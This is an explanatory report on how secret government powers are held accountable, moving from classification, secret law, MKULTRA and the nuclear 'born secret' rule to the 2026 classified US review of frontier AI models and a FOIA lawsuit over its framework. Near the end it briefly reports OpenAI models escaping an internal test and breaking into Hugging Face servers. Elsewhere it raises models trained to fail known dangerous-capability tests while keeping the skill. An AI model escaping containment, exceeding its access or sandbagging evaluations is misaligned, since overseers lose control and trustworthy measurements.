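# Keeping secret AI oversight accountable: lessons from nuclear secrecy, cryptography controls, secret patents and the FISA court

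## What makes a secret government power accountable?

Few people dispute that the United States government should keep some secrets, such as the design of a warhead or the name of an informant, because an adversary could use them to do harm. The government also holds secret powers. Officials tap communications, order inventors to keep quiet and put people on no-fly lists, much of it under rules or in proceedings that the public never sees. In 2026 they extended this practice to the most capable AI models through Executive Order 14409, which Edwards (2026), in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*, reported as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity.

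A power is accountable when someone other than the official who holds it can learn how the official used it, check that use against a rule, and get mistakes corrected. Many people can do this for an ordinary agency, but very few may be able to for a secret one, and most disputes over secret powers are about who those people should be.

### How classification works

Classification is the formal marking of government information as secret, which makes unauthorized disclosure punishable. Presidents have run the system by executive order since the Second World War. Hathaway notes in *Secrecy's End* that nuclear weapons information, now called Restricted Data, is an exception because Congress protected it by statute.

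The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the modern rules. An official may classify information only with written authority that traces back to the president. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do. Information is marked Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

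The limits look strict on paper. An official who classifies information must set a date or event on which the secrecy ends. The default is ten years and the usual ceiling is twenty-five, though the ceiling does not apply to human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Nobody may classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to spare an agency embarrassment.

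To see a secret, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their official duties require the information. The holder of the document judges that need. According to a briefing pamphlet for cleared employees, posted on the archive site The Black Vault, holders should confirm a colleague's identity, clearance and need to know before sharing anything. So a Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to every Top Secret file, and an auditor with the right clearances can still face a holder who doubts that the audit requires the document.

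Hathaway counts 4.2 million Americans with clearances in 2019, about 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level. Any of them who copies or summarizes a classified document carries its marking over to the new one, and needs no classifying authority to do so. They produce nearly 50 million classified documents a year. J. William Leonard, a former director of the office that oversees the system, told Congress in 2004 that more than half of the information that met the criteria ought not to be classified. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), recalled getting a "Merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret. Overclassification was still a focus of the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025.

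### Secret facts and secret law

Governments can keep both facts and law secret. The design of a warhead is a secret fact. Secret law is a rule, or an official reading of a rule, that binds people or guides officials but that the government doesn't publish. Similarly, candidates accept that an examination board keeps its questions secret before the exam, but keeping the syllabus and the pass mark secret would be quite different.

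In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) counts a text as law if it sets general rules that the relevant officials treat as binding on themselves, so even a memorandum or a manual can qualify. Such a text is secret law if the general public can't read it, even if Congress and the courts have. Manes compares this with criminal procedure, where people accept that a judge may seal a particular search warrant but nobody would accept keeping the law on searches secret.

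The No-Fly List is the clearest example. Federal officials drew it from a larger terrorist watch list that they built after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they withheld the basic rules for adding and removing people. A traveler turned away at the airport could see the effect, but could not find out which behavior had drawn officials' attention or argue that they had broken their own rules.

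Officials have reasons for keeping rules secret. Publishing a rule can reveal the program it governs, and people who know the criteria for a watch list can avoid meeting them. Manes accepts that such reasons sometimes hold, and so grades secret rules instead of condemning them all. On this scale, a secret rule is worse the more it affects the public, the less anyone could have foreseen it, the less detail officials disclose, the longer the secrecy lasts and the fewer people know about it.

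The number of people who know about a secret also affects whether anyone can challenge it. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* distinguishes shallow secrets, where members of the public know that the government is withholding some particular item, from deep secrets, where a small group of officials conceals the fact that it is concealing anything. People can sue over a shallow secret or campaign against it, but they can't object to a deep secret because they don't know it exists.

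### What secrecy does to the ordinary checks

Most of the checks on a federal agency depend on publication. An agency normally publishes its rules, and before adopting a new one it has to announce the proposal and take public comments, a procedure called notice and comment. It also gives reasons for its rules. Deeks (2019) observes in *Secret Reason-Giving* that public reasons let the people affected assess a rule, and that having to give them can improve decisions and deter abuse. Security agencies mostly skip these steps. Manes notes that the national security exception in administrative procedure law shields most security rules from public comment and from serious review by judges.

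Courts can hear only the cases people bring, and people can't challenge government actions they don't know about. Judges who do get a case often doubt their own competence on security matters and defer to officials' predictions of harm. Hathaway found no prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, the main statute against leaks, in which the court had examined whether a document deserved its classification.

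The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses, but it exempts properly classified ones. If a record's existence is itself classified, the Obama administration's classification order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists. An agency may even classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and decides document by document.

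The remaining checks are the press and the voters. Reporters can publish what sources give them, but a source who hands over classified material risks prison. Voters can punish only what they know about. In 2017 the Defense Department classified its counts of troops overseas, which it had routinely published until then. According to Hathaway, a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit eventually forced disclosure, and the figures showed that the Trump administration had not cut troop levels in Iraq until the very end of the president's term and had never completed the promised withdrawal from Syria. The figures appeared in March 2021, four months after the presidential election in which voters might have used them.

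### Secrecy surrogates and the double black box

When the public cannot see how the government uses a power, a few people and institutions monitor it on the public's behalf. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls them secrecy surrogates. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) reviews the traditional ones: the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, the federal courts, and the leakers and whistleblowers inside the agencies. Deeks finds all of them weak. Committee members often lack the incentive to press hard and sometimes lack the experience. Leakers disclose information sporadically and can do real damage. Whistleblowers, who take complaints through legal channels, often suffer illegal retaliation. Those channels did work in 2019, when a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president passed from an inspector general to Congress and led to impeachment hearings. Deeks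 considers the case notable partly because the channels so rarely work this way.

Deeks adds surrogates from outside the federal government: technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies. They have knowledge or infrastructure that the executive needs, and they can object in private without leaking anything. Their leverage lasts only while the executive needs their cooperation. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, doubts that AI companies will restrain anyone, since they are urging agencies to adopt their products and warning that regulation would slow them down. That doubt is fair for companies as suppliers, but a company that is itself the target of a secret restriction has every reason to object. Its difficulty is finding somebody with the power to hear the objection.

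Deeks has since applied the idea to AI in Just Security. There, Deeks describes national security decision-making as one black box, because it is classified, and AI as another, because users and even programmers generally can't tell how a system reached its recommendation. An agency that uses AI in a secret program puts one box inside the other, creating a "double black box". A senator or judge with access to the classified information may still be unable to learn the reasons for a decision.

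According to the book excerpt in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an agency lawyer may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, and therefore unable to say whether the government collected it lawfully. When a system makes a mistake, the blame could fall on the developer, the people who trained it or the officials who relied on it, and classification already makes it hard to learn which agency acted. Contractors build many of the systems and are not subject to FOIA. The excerpt also reports that staff of a national commission on AI interviewed officials of varying seniority who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

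Deeks proposes that Congress require reports on high-risk uses of AI, modeled on the reports it already gets on covert action. Patel points out that covert action reports assume separate, identifiable events, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, so somebody has to decide what counts as an event. Deeks and Patel are writing about AI that agencies use, but a similar difficulty arises when officials secretly judge AI that companies have built. Their decision rests on tests of a system that nobody fully understands, so a reviewer would need the test results as well as the rule they applied.

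### Supervision inside the agency

Weak outside checks matter more if secret agencies supervise themselves poorly. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) gives a reason to expect that they will, and the reason has little to do with bad character or small budgets.

Their argument starts from a formal model with a researcher, who has a risky idea, and a manager, who can approve it or refuse. Whoever authorizes controversial research bears its full political cost, *k*. A manager who didn't know about it bears only a fraction, *x*, because people expect secret agencies to keep things even from their own bosses. Now suppose that the researcher has quietly gone ahead, and that the manager can check at no expense and with perfect accuracy. A manager who checks and finds something too ugly to approve must shut it down, and gains nothing. A manager who doesn't check keeps a probability λ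 that the research will succeed and yield a net benefit *B*. Ignorance is therefore the better choice whenever

λ*B* > *x* · E[*k*],

where E[*k*] is the cost the manager would expect such hidden research to carry. Textbook accounts of supervision blame poor oversight on the expense of watching. Here watching is free and the manager still declines. Congress could raise *x* by law, making ignorance a poorer excuse, but in an extension of the model it may choose not to, because it wants the inventions too and fears that wider sharing would help foreign spies.

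Their grimmer case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge, set aside $300,000 free of financial controls, and let the researchers experiment at will. Gottlieb's team gave people LSD without their knowledge, including some whom sex workers had lured to a safe house in San Francisco. One unwitting subject, a civilian Army employee named Frank Olson, died in a fall from a hotel window within weeks of being dosed. An internal inquiry faulted the unit's precautions, and Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing "poor judgment". No one's career suffered, and investigators never widened the inquiry to the whole program. Experiments continued for years. When Congress later asked for the files, Gottlieb had already destroyed them on the verbal order of Richard Helms, a manager in the program's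 early days who had become director.

A classified program can evidently be closely supervised if its managers and legislators know the details. In the 1950s, a group of Air Force officers wanted to build a reconnaissance satellite. Their project was classified, but they reported its details to Congress, and the secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, barred anyone from building even a mockup without his prior approval. He then refused to start serious development. The officers got around him by adding further secrecy inside the government, with a plan to cancel the project publicly and restart it covertly under the CIA. The plan succeeded and produced CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite.

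The two cases were chosen to illustrate a model, so they can't show how often managers prefer not to know. Gottlieb never explained why the managers heard so little. Officials also changed their minds about satellites after the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, so secrecy can't fully explain CORONA. Still, the MKULTRA record fits the model closely, and it suggests that overseers who only have the right to request files may not use it, because not knowing is convenient.

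### Five tests

These failures suggest five questions to put to any secret power.

1. **Is the rule public?** Officials may have to hide a target or a test question. Hiding the standard itself needs a much better reason.
2. **Can the person bound by it appeal to someone independent?** That means someone who doesn't answer to the official who made the decision.
3. **Does anyone outside the agency see the file?** A summary by the agency is a poor substitute, and so is a right of access that nobody has a duty to use.
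4. **When does the restriction lapse?** If it ends on a set date unless someone renews it, officials have to justify it again. Without a date, the burden falls on whoever wants it lifted.
5. **What must be published about its use?** Even a yearly count of orders tells people that there is something to ask about, and so turns a deep secret into a shallow one.

The classification system does only moderately well by this standard. Its rules are public, and its markings carry dates. A cleared employee who thinks a marking is wrong can appeal to an interagency panel, as can a member of the public whose declassification request has failed, but everyone on the panel works for the executive branch. The Obama administration order lets the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body in the National Archives, inspect agencies on site. However, an agency head who considers some category of information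 too sensitive can object to the president and keep the inspectors out until the president answers. The panel has to tell the public about its final decisions, but nothing in the order required the Defense Department to announce that it had stopped publishing troop counts.

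## What is secret about the US review of frontier AI models?

President Trump publicly ordered a review of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Officials then wrote the working rules and went through them with a group of technology companies, but declined to publish them. The rules for classifying documents, by contrast, are public. A nonprofit sued for the text of the review rules, and by early November 2026 it had a list of the documents but none of their contents.

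### What the president ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It fills three pages of the Federal Register, and the part on reviewing AI models takes up less than one.

The review starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers can score different models. Trump's order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning hacking. The agencies also had to settle the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. Officials may share the assessments with developers and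 researchers "as appropriate". The order does not include the tasks, the threshold or any indication of who decides what is appropriate.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define a covered frontier model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the review to run as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking a regulator would normally go through, because the NSA's director, not a civilian regulator, decides what counts as a covered model.

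The agencies had the same 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for dealing with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", which are outside organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early. These partners can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a comparable model. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls the government's access an "early look".

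Under the order, the 30-day window closes when the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, though reporters often describe it as a window before public release. The government therefore sees the model first, the partners next and the public last, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

Nothing in the order's section on AI models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing one. Under a closing clause, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Most executive orders end with a similar clause, but it matters more here because the finding is secret. A developer who thinks the NSA's director has misjudged a model can't sue for a breach of the order, and neither can a company that officials turn down as a trusted partner. Either would have to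 sue under some other law.

The administration needed the arrangement to be voluntary. Trump cited the Constitution and the laws in general but no particular statute, and according to an analysis in Just Security, officials could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, states this view in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Critics can point to June 2026, when a private letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, and OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit new models to partners that the government had vetted. Any developer deciding whether to cooperate would remember both. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that no company can opt out of the NSA's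 benchmarking, and the order doesn't make the tests depend on anyone's consent. However, under the order itself, a finding from these tests has little effect beyond making a model eligible for the voluntary steps.

The order has almost none of the features that would make a secret power accountable. A developer cannot appeal a finding, and no one outside the executive branch has to look at the file. Neither the findings nor the program has an end date. Officials don't have to publish a yearly count of the models they review.

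### What officials wrote and who saw it

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. People outside the process had expected to read the framework because Trump had classified the benchmarking but not the framework. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean that the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

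On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to give details only to companies taking part (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). When reporters asked whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

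What the public knows of the contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. They described the main points for Axios' *Scoop*:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- The framework leaves out open models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Nothing in it restricts an open model after release.
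- During the 30 days, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, keeps detailed logs of who uses it and limits its own employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit versions as close to release as possible.

These accounts are secondhand, and Forlini's sources described a draft that might still change. The order covers a model if its hacking ability passes a threshold, while the reported framework covers only closed models and uses a vaguer test ("national security risks"). Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's director uses the order's definition, the framework's, or both.

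The obvious practical reason for leaving out open models is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but that is also a reason to review them before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the models that most worry Washington are the open ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would hardly have reached those companies, but it could have reached American developers of open models, some of whom don't know whether they may submit a model or what would happen if they did.

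Secrecy about federal testing predates this order. The government already had agreements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for public transparency either. Officials had also told the federal AI testing center to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

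### The lawsuit for the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had called for in the same order. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July without naming any participants. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), it did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

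Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to fast-track its requests, and they had ten days to decide whether to do so. On August 17 the cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office asked the nonprofit to send its request by another route. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer in time.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can make before deciding the case, requiring the agencies to hand over the records by September 30. Judges rarely grant these in FOIA cases, but they have done so when records would lose their value with time, for example during an impeachment trial. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that this is also true of the AI records. Developers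 release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so several rounds of models would have gone through the review by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. Congress and California's legislature also had votes coming up on related laws.

In the two sides' joint report of September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms officials had given companies for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal from a copy of the letter and noted that it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

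The letter came with a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Because people can hardly argue for the release of a document they have never seen, the agency has to list the records it is withholding, describe each one without giving the secret away, and give the legal and factual grounds for keeping it secret. Protect Democracy had asked for an index in its original request letters of August (Protect Democracy, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the entries, which fall into three groups.

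| What the government withheld | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3, 4 |

**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified under the Obama administration's order, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained in another case. In its letter, the government predicts "grave damage". But in August an official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the text may include classified detail about the threshold. Or the government may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested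 it, which the rules allow.

Agencies have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from secret material, but according to the letter, nothing in the 60 pages can be separated. The company briefings make this claim harder to understand. Officials may show classified text only to people with clearances. If everyone from the companies had one, the briefings were proper. If not, officials presumably used a version without the classified parts, and Exemption 1 would not prevent them from releasing that version.

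**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. The Justice Department keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose, such as one on sensitive information from foreign governments. Here officials rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government. The act is a natural fit for data that a company has handed over, but a strange basis for withholding rules that officials wrote themselves.

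**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information. Officials say they drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, which is a plausible reason to withhold the names. From this explanation, the public also learns that the partners seem to come largely from the AI labs' existing customers. The earliest message is from June 25, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the finished framework.

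**Exemption 5** covers internal advice. The government invokes it for communications with the president, deliberation before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The draft order of May 24 easily qualifies. The finished framework doesn't qualify as deliberation, because courts protect the discussion that leads to a rule but not the rule an agency ends up applying. The government could still win under the privilege for presidential communications, which is broader.

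The government also cites the draft order as the record of the programs' legal authority. That draft is secret and nine days older than the order itself. It includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch on what the law allows. The index has no entry for the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. On paper, the law favors the requester. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarized the standard in an unrelated case, the judge considers the matter afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and puts the burden on the agency. In practice, judges tend to defer to officials who predict harm to national security. Exemption 1 is therefore probably the government's best chance of withholding the framework, and Exemption 5 its best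 chance of withholding the draft.

### Which parts need secrecy?

The administration has not publicly argued for keeping the framework secret, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out. It could make a good case for keeping some of it secret, but a reason to hide the benchmark, the threshold, the companies' data or the procedure often doesn't apply to the others.

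The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. If developers know the questions, a model can learn the answers in training, and its score is then a poor measure of what it can do. A developer who wants to avoid attention could also train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill, which is just as worrying in a test of dangerous abilities. Hacking tasks may also be harmful in themselves, because a realistic one can contain a working method of attack. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so the problems it considers hard might reveal to an adversary what it can and can't do. Few critics dispute any of this, and Protect Democracy left the benchmark out of its requests.

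Whether to publish the threshold is a harder call, because developers can arrange their work to stay just under a known limit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes this problem with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators like compute because they can measure it before training starts. But a developer can plan a training run to fall just below the limit, get more ability out of each calculation as algorithms improve, or add skills later with extra training that uses little compute. Developers might find similar ways around a limit based on hacking scores.

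Keeping the threshold secret does less to prevent gaming than one might expect. A developer who wants to avoid a voluntary review can decline to take part, so gaming the threshold makes sense only if declining has serious consequences. But then the review is compulsory in practice, and developers have a strong claim to know what triggers it. The big labs also have the most to gain from gaming the threshold, and they are the most likely to receive the assessments "as appropriate". The Tech Policy Press article offers a better remedy, which is to treat any threshold, public or classified, as a first screen and follow it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for changes made after training. Officials could then publicly describe the kind of ability that counts, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the exact score secret.

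The Next Web suggests that adversaries could learn from a published framework what reviewers check and what they miss. That is a serious worry about the details of testing, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. An attacker gains very little from knowing that a review exists, who runs it and how long it takes, and much of that is already in the order or the newspapers.

Developers' data deserve protection too. Reviewers may ask about a model's design, its training data and the weaknesses that the developer's testers found. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems would create a target for hackers. If companies feared that rivals could obtain their submissions through FOIA, many would decline to take part, and the voluntary program would fail. The names of trusted partners may also need protecting, since a list of them would show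 a thief which organizations hold an unreleased model. These are reasons to hide what companies submit and who the partners are, but not the criteria officials use to accept or reject a partner.

It is hard to see a good reason to keep the legal basis secret. Knowing which statute the White House relies on would not help a foreign hacker. But without knowing it, legislators can't tell whether the executive branch is using a power that Congress granted or one that it has claimed for itself. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" and not inside the national security apparatus.

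Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", and a company can't volunteer for terms that it hasn't read. Protect Democracy adds that a company that officials leave out can't find out why, which would make favoritism hard to detect. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, argues that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies and shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. That accusation comes from a party to the lawsuit, but published criteria would help an honest administration answer it.

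Outside safety researchers also have reason to want the rules, which would help them decide what to study. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two groups it had invited to investigate, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy points out that these researchers can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, so they may be duplicating its work or leaving a gap that they assume it covers. Revealing a live test is harder than explaining a past accident, but the government could say which kinds of failure it looks for without revealing how it tests for them.

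### Does secrecy favor the largest companies?

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask for the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accept that officials may have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

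They also argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and may help the largest labs capture their regulator. Three big labs commented on the draft, so they had a chance to shape it. Companies that know the requirements can build for them from the start, while the others have to guess. Customers may also come to prefer models that seem to have government approval, as some open-source developers told Nolan they fear.

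The evidence so far is mixed. The reported framework spares open models and probably most smaller companies from review, which saves them time and money. Accounts differ on who attended. The Next Web, citing Semafor, reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source companies, but Forlini's sources saw various smaller firms there. Nvidia, whose chief executive has championed open models, sent staff. The signatories name no developer that has lost business because of the secrecy.

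The index suggests a different competitive problem, among the labs' customers. If officials pick trusted partners from the labs' customer lists, a software company that buys from a big lab might get early access to a powerful tool for finding security flaws. A volunteer who maintains free software may have no way to get it, even though banks and hospitals may depend on that software. The government could address both complaints without revealing any secrets by publishing how organizations can apply and what they have to show.

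### What the states make companies publish

By contrast, California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company manages the dangers of its models, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the state can fine up to $1 million for a first violation.

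California's SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, lets a developer black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The comparison has limits because the companies choose their own tests and thresholds, can describe them vaguely, and are not required by any state law to reveal what the NSA knows about hacking. But federal officials could do the same with their seven-page framework by publishing the definitions, steps, deadlines and rules for choosing partners, blacking out any line that reveals a test or a score, and explaining each redaction. This would also help state legislators. When Protect Democracy went to court, California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards they had drafted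 without seeing the federal framework.

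## How did "born secret" work for nuclear information, and who checked it?

Federal review of frontier AI models is voluntary on paper, but the secrecy rules for nuclear information apply to everyone. If a physicist who has never worked for the government or seen its files works out a new way to build a nuclear bomb, that idea is automatically a government secret. Lawyers call this rule "born secret" or "born classified". Some AI policy researchers now suggest a similar rule for AI research, so it matters how well Congress's original rule worked for nuclear information.

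### What Congress made secret

During the Second World War, the Army kept everything about the atomic bomb project secret, including its existence. Afterwards, Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, called for free publication of basic science and would have let officials restrict only the related techniques. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), McMahon's Senate committee then dropped the distinction between science and technique and created a new category, Restricted Data.

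Congress put the category into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1954 it rewrote the Act to let private companies into nuclear power, but it left this part almost unchanged. Restricted Data means "all data" concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

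Nuclear information on these subjects is secret until officials declassify it or remove it from the category. Under the ordinary system, information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would do damage.

The words "all data" set no limit on who produced the data, and Congress never clearly said whether it meant to include data produced by private people. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Army's project, that he saw "considerable indication" that Congress did. He suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseers in Congress, but the suggestion led to no change. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act covered private people's data, because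 Congress would surely have mentioned such a drastic step, but officials kept to the broad reading.

Anyone who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used that way can get up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. But the House committee found that private people commit no crime merely by possessing such data, and that officials can't make them submit it for clearance. An author therefore has to guess whether a manuscript is secret.

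### How information leaves the category

The Act requires officials to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to release whatever they can publish "without undue risk" to defense and security (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*). If the data mainly concern the use of weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the president settles any dispute. By 1980 the Energy Department had inherited the power to make the original decision, and only officials of assistant secretary rank or higher could exercise it. Lower officials then applied the decision to particular documents. The department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, doubted that anyone could reverse a proper release, since it might already have changed the status of thousands of documents.

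The commission released information slowly at first. It inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all secret until someone reviewed them, and took more than a year to release a substantial number. In August 1948 it opened most research in physics and biology, but kept fission, weapons and the properties of the heaviest elements secret. That effectively ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

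Critics took their complaints to Congress. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, proposed that atomic data should be "born free" unless they concerned weapons or the commission found a positive reason to hide them. The House considered a clause that would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials made a new finding, but Congress did not enact it. In 1956 an expert panel recommended limiting the born-secret rule to weapons. The commission objected that the military would then decide what to classify in its own reactor work, a decision that Congress had given to civilians.

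Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was still secret. Scientists therefore published only what they knew to be stale. The definition of Restricted Data was public, unlike the government's rules for reviewing AI models, but researchers whose work was near the boundary still couldn't find out where it was.

### Private centrifuges and lasers

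The commission avoided the question of private research through the 1950s because every company that handled Restricted Data had signed a contract or an access agreement with the commission. In 1960, several American companies took an interest in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and officials didn't want American companies to fall behind. They also feared that small, cheap, easily hidden plants would spread nuclear weapons.

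Commission staff first assumed that a company which didn't want government data would be free of the government's conditions, but five months later they proposed applying the conditions to those companies too. Under the rule the commission adopted in April 1961, a company with a centrifuge permit had to share its technical results and license its inventions to the government, whether or not it had asked for secret data. The commission did not openly state its premise that private research on centrifuges would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

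By 1964 the government's centrifuge work was far ahead of the companies', and staff wanted to stop giving companies government data while still controlling the data companies produced themselves. They drafted a regulation called Part 26, which would require anyone sharing privately produced Restricted Data to have a permit. The commissioners sent the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the large utilities and equipment makers, instead of publishing it for comment. The Forum raised practical objections, mostly about trade secrets, and staff addressed them point by point.

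The constitutional objections came only after the commission published a version in 1967. The New York City Bar Association argued that the Act did not mention private data and that the regulation would violate the First Amendment's free speech protections. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint, meaning a government ban imposed before publication. Staff revised the draft again, but in January 1969 the commissioners were still not convinced, and they never adopted Part 26. Officials in 2026 also took their AI framework to companies first. The history of Part 26 suggests that large companies will fix what is inconvenient to them and leave the larger questions to outsiders, who can raise them only if they see the text.

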